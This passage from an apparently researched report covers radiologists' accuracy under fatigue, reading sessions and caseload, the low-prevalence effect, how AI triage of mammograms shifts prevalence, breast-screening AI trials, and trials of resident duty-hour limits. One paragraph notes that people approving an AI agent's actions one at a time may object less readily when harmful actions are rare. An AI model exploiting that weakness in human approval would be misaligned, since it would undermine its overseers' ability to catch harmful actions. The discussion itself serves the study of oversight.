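Other results are mixed. Aquino and colleagues describe a study by Sammer and colleagues in which peer reviewers found the most problems in pediatric radiologists' reports from 5 p.m. to 10 p.m. and the fewest in those from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., even though the radiologists read the most cases per hour overnight. Huhtanen and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, found no significant difference between morning, evening and night in 1,006 bone X-rays, but they had only 67 missed findings, too few to detect a modest change. In a later *Correction*, they noted that residents had made more errors at night.

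Several other things change after dark besides the reader's tiredness:

- **Seniority.** Aquino and colleagues cite surveys in which about 40% of institutions left children's imaging to trainees for at least part of the time outside normal hours. A raw comparison of day and night there partly compares specialists with trainees. Patel and colleagues avoided this by studying only fellows.
- **Choice of shift.** Some people are naturally more alert in the evening and adapt better to night work. A hospital with a permanent night team may have selected them, so its results might not apply to a radiologist who usually works days.
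- **Case mix.** Emergencies make up more of the work at night, and the types of scan change. In Shanghai, CT made up about nine of every ten examinations late at night. Such cases may be harder even for a rested reader.

*Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time* is a study of 2,947 ankle X-rays. Reports written between midnight and 8 a.m. had more major discrepancies, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers did not know how long each doctor had been working, so they could not separate the effect of the time of night from the effect of hours already worked.

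### Time of day in mammography

Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) studied 197 radiologists who read test sets of mammograms in workshops. Their specificity was 82.7% between 8 and 10 a.m., 71.7% between 10 a.m. and noon, 81.4% between 2 and 4 p.m. and 74.0% between 4 and 6 p.m., according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms Focus on Early Morning and Mid Afternoon*. If tiredness simply built up during the day, accuracy would have been lowest in the late afternoon. The share of cancers they located did not change significantly with the time of day. The researchers adjusted for specialist training in mammography, but the radiologists who read at different hours may have differed in other ways. A third of the cases were cancers, far more than in screening.

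Studies of real screening disagree on the direction of any change. In England, Stinton and colleagues found that the odds of recall (asking a woman back for more tests) were 7% higher for mammograms read between 5 p.m. and 1 a.m. than at other times, with no significant change in the number of cancers found. AuntMinnie's *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls* reports that the odds of recall rose by 7% with every hour in an American study. DBT, or digital breast tomosynthesis, is a kind of mammography that produces many image slices of each breast. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2022) said that the increase appeared among less experienced radiologists reading these images, with no sign of one among those with more than five years' experience.

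The pattern in Norway was the opposite. *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* (2020) analysed 2.9 million readings, and the same team later reported in summary that sensitivity fell and specificity rose through the day. Norwegian readers seem to have become less inclined to call a mammogram suspicious as the day went on, while some American readers became more inclined to. A deferral rule that used the hour of the day would need a local estimate of its effect, since these studies differ on whether false alarms rise or fall.

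### Position in the session

A radiologist may read a hundred cases between breaks. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six earlier reading tests to see how detection performance changed during each session. Two of these were Krupinski's tests of fracture and lung nodule detection.

| Session | Change in sensitivity, in percentage points | Change in specificity, in percentage points |
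|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15 | +8 |
| 50 mammograms | −7 (not significant) | +7 (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 (not significant) | +27 |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 | +5 (not significant) |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 | +3 (not significant) |

The loss on the CT scans was much larger than the four points that residents lost between morning and evening on the same test. Readers gave the lowest possible score to 10% of the scans with nodules among the first 25 scans, and to 41% among the last 25. The computer also set the scrolling speed in this test, so a reader whose attention slipped could not go back. However, the researchers used only a few orders of cases. If harder nodules happened to come late in most of them, part of the loss would be due to the cases rather than the readers.

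In reading tests, up to three quarters of the cases are abnormal, and the readers know that nobody's health depends on their answers. Breast screening allows a much larger test in real conditions. In England two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and in the CO-OPS trial, which included more than a million women, the second reader went through half of the batches in the reverse order from the first. If readers miss more cancers late in a batch, reversing the order should help, because the two readers would then be least accurate on different women's mammograms. Reversing the order made no difference, with readers finding cancer in 0.88% of women when the order was reversed and 0.87% when it was the same.

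The batches were short, at about 35 women each, but many readers read several in a row. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's timestamps to follow 360 readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.69% by the 100th case and 3.24% by the 200th. Specificity rose, and sensitivity did not change significantly. By the standard measures, discriminability stayed the same while the criterion for recall became stricter. The average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

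The researchers knew which women developed symptoms of cancer within three years of screening, so they could count cancers that both readers had missed. Recall fell in the same way whether readers went through a batch forwards or backwards, which means the women at the end were not simply healthier. It also fell within sessions of every length, so the decline did not come from fast, confident readers choosing longer sessions.

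Breaks partly reset the pattern. The recall rate started at about 5% after a gap of eight hours or more, and at about 4.7% when shorter breaks also counted. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore argue against forced breaks and for letting readers choose how long their sessions last.

Like the English readers, Norwegian readers became stricter as their sessions went on, but no worse at telling cancers from normal tissue. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found that sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the 10th case to 85.9% at the 150th, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. In every 10,000 readings, that is about three fewer cancers found and 110 fewer false alarms. These figures give a $d'$, which measures how well readers separate cancers from normal tissue, of 2.83 at the 10th case and 2.82 at the 150th.

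The two countries may not differ on missed cancers either. The English study estimated that the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 cases, that amounts to about 4% fewer cancers found, with an interval from 11% fewer to 2% more. The study therefore did not detect a loss, but Norway's 5% decline over the first 100 cases is well within that interval.

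The Norwegian study counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader had flagged it, so it left out every cancer that both readers overlooked. The number of cancers found by at least one reader also fell, from 4.6 per 1,000 readings at the 10th case to about 4.4 at the 150th. Either the women later in a session had fewer cancers, or both readers were missing more of them. Some centres had told readers about suspicious cases in advance, and readers took these first, leaving fewer cancers for later. Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three cases of each session for this reason, but that might not have removed the whole effect.

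Accuracy may decline sooner when images are more complicated and take longer to read. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study of a shortened breast scan, sensitivity tended to fall and specificity tended to rise as batches got longer. Overall accuracy tended to worsen beyond 50 scans.

### Caseload and reading speed

Radiologists can have a heavy workload at any hour, so studies of time of day can't show how workload itself affects accuracy. The study of 2.9 million examinations found more major discrepancies when radiologists read more cases. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ivanovic and colleagues, in which specialists in brain and spine imaging made fewer errors on shifts with fewer cases.

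*Effect of work hours, caseload, shift type and experience* examined hours and pace together among residents covering nights and weekends. The odds of a discrepancy were 1.6 times as high with more cases per hour, 1.5 times as high on long on-call shifts as on a nights-only rota, and 1.3 times as high for junior residents as for senior ones. The odds were also 1.3 times as high on weekend on-call shifts as on weekday ones, although weekend shifts lasted 15 hours and weekday shifts 24, so the number of hours did not explain all the differences. About three quarters of shifts had no discrepancies.

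Not every study finds that accuracy falls later in the day. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* studied radiographers, who take the images and in some hospitals give a first opinion on them. Their workload grew by almost half from each shift to the next over the day, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between shifts. They could decline to give an opinion, so they may have kept their accuracy up by skipping hard cases.

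None of these studies assigned caseloads at random. Busy shifts may also bring sicker patients, more interruptions and fewer colleagues to ask. So a hospital that cut the caseload without changing those might benefit less than you would expect from the odds ratios.

Reading speed is even harder to interpret. Ivanovic and colleagues found in another study that errors were more common in cases that took longer to read, presumably because difficult cases take longer and cause more errors. If so, comparing fast and slow readings would make fast reading look safer than it is. Following the same readers through a session avoids some of this bias. They nearly always speed up, by 9% to 23% in the reading tests and by about 25% over 200 cases in English screening.

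Whether reading faster does harm may depend on how much time readers spent on each case to begin with. In Norway the median time per case fell from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in the odds of finding a cancer. That estimate assumes that nothing else, such as waning concentration, made readers both faster and more likely to miss cancers. English readers spent longer on each case, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this may be why those readers could speed up without missing noticeably more cancers.

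### The main studies compared

| Study | Setting and size | Measure | Later in the day, shift or session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krupinski and colleagues, fractures | Reading test; 40 readers, 60 cases | AUC | Worse: 0.885 to 0.852 |
| Krupinski and colleagues, lung nodules | Reading test; 44 readers, 100 CT scans | Accuracy | Worse for residents (79% to 75%); no significant change for attending radiologists |
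| Hanna and colleagues | Reading test after a night shift; 12 readers, 20 cases | AUC | Worse: 0.926 to 0.806 |
| Ruutiainen and colleagues | Hospital records; 10 residents, 8,062 reports | Major discrepancies | Worse: 1% to 2% in the last two hours |
| Patel and colleagues | Hospital records; fellows reading body CT | Errors | Worse: 2% by day, 3% in the evening and overnight |
| Zhou and colleagues | Clinical records; MRI and CT of blood vessels | Major discrepancies | Worse: 0.15% by day, 0.23% overnight |
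| Wu and colleagues | Emergency department; 14 junior radiologists, 8,338 reports | Corrections by seniors | Fewer late in shifts; no significant difference between day and night |
| Huhtanen and colleagues | Hospital records; 1,006 bone X-rays | Errors | No significant difference between shifts |
| Alshabibi and colleagues | Workshop test; 197 mammogram readers | Specificity | Up and down through the day |
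| CO-OPS trial | English screening; over a million women | Cancers found | No gain from reversing the second reader's order |
| Taylor-Phillips and colleagues | English screening; 360 readers, over a million women | Sensitivity and recall | Sensitivity without significant change; recall down from 4.66% to 3.24% |
| Backmann and colleagues | Norwegian screening; 148 readers, 2.9 million readings | Sensitivity and specificity | Sensitivity down from 88.6% to 85.9%; specificity up from 94.8% to 95.9% |

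## Why are rare findings missed, and how does triage change how rare they are?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening, so a reader can go through a few hundred mammograms without seeing one, whereas in many reading tests at least half of the images are abnormal. An algorithm that removes normal images makes abnormal ones less rare among those that remain, so it could change how accurately people read even if they are just as tired as before.

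### The same targets, less often

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Unlike the observers in Mackworth's clock test, the volunteers could look at each image for as long as they liked.

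Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the routine screening work of 14 radiologists. This raised prevalence from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the 14 read the 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the session. In the session, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

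The setting changed along with the prevalence, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain it, since readers should try harder for real patients than for a test. But readers in a test know that someone will mark their answers, and they may be interrupted less.

False alarms were less common in routine work (20%) than in the session (27%), but the difference was not significant. The readers' $d'$ was also lower in routine work (1.37) than in the session (1.79), which a stricter criterion alone would not explain. With only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, that gap could be due to chance, but the readers may also have searched less thoroughly in routine work.

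Wolfe estimates from this study that low prevalence might cause perhaps half of the misses in breast screening. Fifty cancers at one hospital are limited evidence for such a large estimate, but he also cites similar effects in specialists reading cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners.

There is much more laboratory evidence. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a target prevalence of 1% to 30% with one of about 50%. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than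 half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons had usable data available.

The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of confirmed "no" answers teaches people how rare targets are. Radiologists seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate the effect in hospitals. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, they do the opposite and count more borderline items as targets when real ones become rare.

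This is relevant to people who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time, if few of those actions are harmful. Judging a proposed action is not a visual search, but Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which low prevalence also made people less willing to report a target when matching faces and spotting road hazards, provided they got feedback. So approvers might object less readily as harmful actions become rarer, although experiments on images and faces can't show by how much.

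### Why people miss them

The simplest explanation is that people answer "no" out of habit. When 99 of every 100 answers are "no", they may press that key before they have finished deciding. Fleck and Mitroff proposed this, and researchers can test it by letting people correct their previous answer. Kunar cites several experiments in which people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even after researchers excluded the errors people corrected, so habit accounts for only part of the effect.

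Wolfe and Van Wert proposed two further causes. People stop searching sooner, because long searches seldom turn anything up, and they require more evidence before they call something a target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) adds a possible fourth. Knowing what a target looks like normally draws the eyes towards similar objects, and this guidance may weaken when the target hardly ever appears.

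| Cause | What happens to the target | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "no" | The person notices it but presses the wrong key | Misses that people correct when they can change their last answer |
| Early stopping | The person never looks at it | Faster "no" answers; eye tracking shows that people inspect less of the image |
| Stricter criterion | The person looks at it and dismisses it | Misses rise while false alarms fall; the eyes rest on targets that the person then rejects |
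| Weaker guidance | The eyes go to other objects first | Eye tracking shows fewer looks at objects that resemble the target |

To separate these causes, researchers need to know where people looked. Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) reports that the radiologists never looked at about 30% of the nodules they missed. They looked at another 25% for less than 600 milliseconds, and at the remaining 45% for longer before wrongly dismissing them.

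In laboratory searches for rare targets, early stopping seems to matter more. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites research in which people had never looked at most of the rare targets they missed. Becker and colleagues describe experiments that used eye tracking to show people which parts of each image they hadn't searched, but this did not make them search more thoroughly or miss fewer rare targets.

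Two other experiments that Becker and colleagues describe suggest that the criterion alone can produce the low-prevalence effect. In the first, people picked the object that most resembled the target instead of answering yes or no, and the effect disappeared. In the second, they picked an object in the same way and then said whether it was the target. The effect returned at that second step, so people were rejecting rare targets they had already picked.

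### Experiments that found no effect

Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found that radiologists missed a smaller share of the rarer lesions. Ten radiologists and ten novices each viewed 2,000 lung CT slices, for at most a second per slice. A bulla (an air pocket that is usually harmless) appeared in 40% of the slices, a hazy nodule that can be an early cancer in 8%, and an obvious cancer in 2%. The radiologists missed 4.3% of the bullae, 1.7% of the nodules and 1.5% of the cancers.

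Several features of the test may explain this. The lesions were easy to see, and the radiologists missed only about six of 400 cancers, too few for rarity to have much visible effect. Half of the slices contained a lesion, so nobody had reason to stop searching early or to answer "no" out of habit. Radiologists also know that a cancer is always worth mentioning, unlike many bullae. The novices lacked that knowledge, and their miss rate rose from 6.7% for bullae to 8.7% for nodules and 11.5% for cancers, although these differences were not significant.

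A 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change readers' AUC. This also only appears to contradict the low-prevalence effect, because AUC stays the same when readers merely become stricter. Evans and colleagues report that when Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings did change with prevalence, in a way that fits a shift in criterion. Both results therefore agree with the meta-analysis.

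### What triage does to prevalence

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 10,000 women who attend breast screening, 60 have cancer. The AI clears 6,000 examinations, one of which contains a cancer, and radiologists read the other 4,000.

| Group | Examinations | Cancers | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 60 | 0.60% |
| Cleared by the AI | 6,000 | 1 | 0.02% |
| Read by radiologists | 4,000 | 59 | 1.48% |

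The change depends on two properties of the AI: the share of cancers it passes on, $s$, and the share of healthy examinations it passes on, $f$. If $\pi$ is the prevalence before triage and $\pi'$ the prevalence among the examinations that people read, then

$$\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{s}{f}$$

Here $s$ is 59/60 and $f$ is 3,941/9,940, so triage multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.48.

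An ideal reader, who knows the prevalence and always weighs a miss against a false alarm in the same way, would recall a woman after triage on evidence 2.48 times weaker than before. In the signal detection model behind $d'$, the criterion would move by $\ln(2.48)/d'$. For a reader who starts with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 96%, this shift of 0.32 would raise sensitivity to 92% and lower specificity to 92%. Among the 4,000 examinations, the reader would find three or four more cancers than with the old criterion and raise about 140 more false alarms.

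Real readers may adjust less than this, or more slowly. Few experiments cover the relevant range. In most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled, 2% to 5% of images had targets, and the comparison was always with about 50%. Becker and colleagues' experiments suggest that the adjustment depends on how common people believe targets to be. A radiologist might adjust at once if they know that software has removed the obviously normal cases, but might otherwise take months to notice.

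Triage also changes the mix of images. Before triage, the reader in the example would raise false alarms on 4% of the 9,940 healthy women, or about 398. If the AI also flagged all 398 of those images and passed them on, the reader would raise the same 398 false alarms among only 3,941 healthy women. Specificity would fall from 96% to 90%, even though the reader judged each image the same way as before.

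A hospital therefore can't assume that error rates measured before triage will apply afterwards. This is a problem for any deferral rule trained on old readings, because its decisions change the accuracy of the expert it relies on. If the AI in the example cleared 8,000 examinations and still missed only one cancer, prevalence among the rest would be about 3%, and the readers might behave differently again. The designers would need to remeasure the readers' accuracy after each large change in coverage.

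The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a smartphone game in which players looked for 78 illegal items in airport luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Rarity might not explain the whole gap, because the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Some signs of cancer would remain very rare even after triage. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, notes that a particular marker of breast cancer can be ten times rarer than breast cancer itself. A marker present in one of every 2,000 mammograms would be present in one of every 800 after triage, if the AI passed on every mammogram that had the marker.

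Triage that only reorders cases does not change overall prevalence, because people still read every case. *ICT&Health's AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* (2026) describes such a workflow in California, in which software identifies the women at highest risk so that they get further tests sooner. In the invented example, prevalence would still be 0.6% over the whole list, but the first 4,000 examinations would contain 59 cancers and the last 6,000 only one. A reader who knows the order would therefore have good reason to expect no cancers near the end.

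### When software marks the image

Many systems also mark suspicious areas on images. This can help readers find rare targets, but they may come to rely on the marks. Kunar tested this with students who had no experience of mammography. In each condition they judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a digitally inserted cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of those 100 images and the wrong place in 20, while the other 20 had no box. A box also appeared on a quarter of the normal images.

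Students missed few cancers when the software's box was in the right place, far more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no box. Kunar attributes this to over-reliance on the software and cites an earlier experiment in which a wrong mark did more harm when targets were rare than when they were common.

The timing of the marks affected both misses and false alarms. In one condition of an experiment, the box appeared with the image. In another, the students answered first and could then choose whether to see the box, which they did only 34% of the time. When they had this choice, they missed 32% of cancers and raised false alarms on 17% of normal images, compared with 26% and 30% when the box appeared automatically.

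In a second experiment, the students always answered first, then saw the box and answered again. They missed 21% of cancers when they answered first and 29% when the box appeared with the image, and false alarms did not differ significantly. Most of the improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was in the right place, students missed slightly more cancers if they answered first (11%, compared with 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer. The box did not make them search again carefully, since their second answer took about half a second on average, compared with about 1.3 seconds for the first.

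The students saw cancers in 10% of images, far more often than screening radiologists do, and the inserted cancers came from only four originals. We can therefore infer little about radiologists' error rates from theirs. But in a real system it is easy to change whether readers see the mammogram or the algorithm's output first, and Kunar notes that American regulators already require readers to view the mammogram alone first.

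### Trials and deployments in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial is the largest randomised trial with final results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women assigned to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

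The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *Lund University's AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%.

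A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further and let the AI clear some examinations without a radiologist reading them. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, ran this strategy alongside ordinary double reading for the same 31,301 women. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations under the AI strategy but detected 15% more cancers. They also recalled almost 15% more women, an increase above the limit the researchers had set in advance. Detection and recall both rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis.

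| Programme | What the AI did | Reading work | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden (interim results) | Chose one or two readers; supported detection | 44% less | 6.1, compared with 5.1 | 2.2%, compared with 2.0% |
| Córdoba, Spain | Cleared low-risk examinations; supported decisions | 64% less | 7.3, compared with 6.3 | About 15% higher |
| Germany | Supported readers, who still read every examination | No figure | 6.7, compared with 5.7 | 3.7%, compared with 3.8% |
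| Denmark | Supported double reading | 34% less | 8.2, compared with 7.0 | About 21% lower |

The Swedish recall figures come from *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, and the German and Danish results from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The German and Danish programmes did not assign women to AI at random, so other differences between the groups may have affected their results. Detection rose in all four programmes, while recall rose in Spain, fell in Denmark and hardly changed in Sweden and Germany.

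None of these results isolates a change in human accuracy. The Córdoba trial comes closest because both strategies covered the same women, and it found more cancers but also more recalls, as we would expect if readers had adopted a less strict criterion. But the readers also had the AI's help in interpreting the images, which could produce the same pattern. The 80.5% sensitivity in MASAI is for the whole programme, including the AI, not for the radiologists alone.

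Simulations can't answer the question either, since they usually assume that people would read the remaining images as they did before. In a Norwegian study that Yao and Chae (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, triage would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two ways of using AI in place of a second reader, which would have cut reading work by 37% and 44% and recall by 12% and 6%. These estimates all use human readings made at the old prevalence. An earlier study simulated triage in which radiologists read only the most suspicious 30% of examinations. According to *AuntMinnie's Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists*, the researchers acknowledged that their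 study could not show how radiologists would perform if they really read only those.

A direct test would give radiologists the same cancers in lists with different prevalence, with the AI's marks hidden. Reliably detecting a rise in sensitivity from 86% to 92% would take roughly 420 cancers in each condition, which at a prevalence of 0.6% means about 70,000 mammograms in the low-prevalence list alone. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a trial launched in November 2026 will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. That would be enough women to detect such a change if some of the radiologists read their share of the images without seeing the AI's marks.

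## Do limits on duty hours reduce medical errors?

Shorter shifts reduced serious medical errors in one trial of hospital doctors and increased them in another. Two other trials found no evidence that allowing longer shifts led to more deaths. Staffing probably explains much of the disagreement, because a hospital that shortens shifts without hiring more doctors gives each doctor more patients.

### The rules

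In the United States, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets residents' working hours. In 2003 it limited shifts to 24 hours, plus up to six more for certain duties. From 2011, according to NEJM Journal Watch, interns (first-year residents) could work shifts of at most 16 hours and more senior residents 28, with at least eight hours off between shifts. In 2017 the ACGME again allowed interns to work shifts of 24 to 28 hours.

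European law focuses more on the working week. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025) explain in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* that a 48-hour weekly limit has applied to healthcare since 2009, along with rest periods that allow shifts of up to 13 hours.

Spain tightened its rules for residents in November 2026 through BOE's *Real Decreto 951/2026, de 4 de noviembre* (2026), citing patient safety as one reason. From September 2027, residents will work at most 17 hours at a stretch, according to Europa Press' *Gobierno aprueba el RD que actualiza las condiciones laborales del residente* (2026), so a resident who has worked seven ordinary hours can add only ten on call. They must then rest for 12 hours, and their working week may average at most 45 hours over a quarter. The residents' association rejected the new rules, as RTVE's *Sanidad limita a 17 horas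 las guardias de los residentes* (2026) reports.

In the same year, the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh barred shifts of more than 24 hours for doctors in specialist training, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OGH Caps Junior Doctors' And Interns' Duty At 48 Hours A Week* (2026) describes a weekly limit introduced that year at one large hospital in Hyderabad.

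South Korea has been testing a 72-hour work week for medical residents. 홍 (2026) reports in *주 72시간 근무에 전공의 만족도↑... 교수부담·숙련도 저하 우려* that it eased residents' fatigue but depended on extra work by the specialists who supervise them. Some of the work therefore moved to the people who are supposed to catch the residents' mistakes.

### A trial that added a doctor

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. Each intern worked both schedules, one in each unit, and the researchers randomly assigned which schedule the intern worked in which unit. On the traditional schedule, three interns shared the work and each stayed overnight every third night. They were scheduled for 77 to 81 hours a week, with up to 34 hours at a stretch. On the new schedule, four interns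 shared the work, and each was scheduled for 60 to 63 hours a week, with about 16 hours at a stretch.

Doctors followed the interns day and night and noted possible errors. Two other doctors, who didn't know which schedule the intern was on, then classified each one. An error counted as serious if it harmed a patient or could easily have done so. Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the new one. (One patient in the unit for one day is one patient-day.) Serious diagnostic errors fell the most, from 18.6 (24 errors) to 3.3 (only three errors), but these counts are small.

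The interns slept nearly an hour more per day on the new schedule and had fewer lapses of attention. Other staff made no more errors than before, so the interns had not simply passed risky work to their colleagues. The main weakness is that the doctors who observed the interns knew which schedule they were on, and may have looked harder for errors on one schedule than on the other.

The trial tested shorter shifts in a hospital that paid for a fourth intern to keep the workload steady. Three interns working about 79 hours a week provide 237 hours of cover, and four working about 61.5 hours provide 246.

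### A trial that did not

The same research group later ran a larger trial, called ROSTERS, and expected a similar result. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial, which studied residents in their second year or above in six American pediatric intensive care units. One schedule included shifts of 24 hours or more, and the other had none longer than 16. Each unit used each schedule for eight months, in random order, after four months of getting used to it.

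This time, residents made more errors on the shorter shifts, with 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0 on the longer ones. The rate was 23% higher, or 53% higher after the researchers adjusted for differences between units and periods. The error rate rose in three of the six units (almost sixfold in one of them), stayed about the same in two and fell by about three quarters in the last.

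Tiredness probably doesn't explain the extra errors. Residents on the shorter shifts slept 52.9 hours a week instead of 49.1, and they slept less than four hours on 9% of days instead of 25%. They also did better on tests of alertness.

However, each resident had an average of 8.8 patients on the shorter shifts, 31% more than the 6.7 on the longer ones. Residents worked about 10% fewer hours per week and the units had 7% more patient-days, but together these would raise the number of patients per resident by only about 18%, so the units probably also changed their rotas in ways that left fewer residents on duty.

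Errors rose in the three units where residents initially had the most patients, and fell in the unit where they had the fewest. We would expect this if heavier workloads caused more errors, but there were only six units, and they may have differed in other ways that affected errors.

### Adjusting for the number of patients

Landrigan and colleagues then tried to estimate what the shorter shifts would have done if the number of patients per resident had stayed the same. They added that number to their statistical model in three different ways:

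| How the model treated patients per resident | Serious errors on shorter shifts, relative to longer ones |
|---|---|
| Left it out (main analysis) | 1.53 |
| As a continuous number | 0.54 |
| In four groups, from lowest to highest | 0.74 |
| In three groups, from lowest to highest | 1.32 |

One could therefore conclude from the same data that shorter shifts nearly halve errors or that they raise them by a third. The researchers call the model unstable. They had only one average number of patients per resident for each unit on each schedule, 12 numbers in all. Since the schedule and the workload changed together, the model had little information to separate their effects. The effect of the schedule also seemed to depend on the workload, and if it did, no single adjusted figure can describe it.

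The new schedule caused at least part of the rise in workload, so adjusting for workload removes some of the schedule's real effect. The unadjusted result is therefore more relevant to a hospital that plans to shorten shifts without hiring, which is roughly what these units did. The adjusted result would suit a hospital that plans to hire enough doctors to keep the workload steady, but none of the three estimates is reliable enough to plan with.

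The researchers' hospital, Brigham and Women's Hospital, was more confident. In the headline of its announcement, it blamed the errors on heavy patient loads. But the trial did not test workload, because it assigned schedules at random, not numbers of patients. The busier units may also have had weaker supervision or worse handovers. The 2004 trial is better evidence for the workload explanation, because errors fell when the hospital added a doctor. However, that trial involved adult patients and less experienced doctors in a single hospital, so staffing was not the only difference between the two trials.

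### Trials that counted deaths

The other two trials tested the 16-hour limit for interns by exempting some training programmes, as long as nobody worked more than 80 hours a week. FIRST did this in surgery, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that deaths and serious complications were equivalent under the two sets of rules. This result led the ACGME to drop the limit in 2017.

iCOMPARE did the same in internal medicine, with 63 programmes. NHLBI's *Individualized Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety and Resident Education (iCOMPARE)* describes a trial designed to show that flexible hours were not meaningfully worse than the 16-hour limit. In the programmes with flexible hours, 12.5% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 12.6% the year before, according to HealthDay (2019). AHRQ PSNet's *Patient safety outcomes under flexible and standard resident duty-hour rules*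 (2019) reports no significant difference between the two groups in deaths or in other indicators of patient safety.

In iCOMPARE, "not meaningfully worse" meant that mortality rose by less than one percentage point relative to the other group. A rise of half a point, or five more deaths per 1,000 patients, could pass that test. Landrigan's group considers the trial's statistical power (its ability to detect a real difference) less than ideal. Penn Medicine quotes Jeffrey Silber, lead author of the project's patient-safety part, calling the results reassuring.

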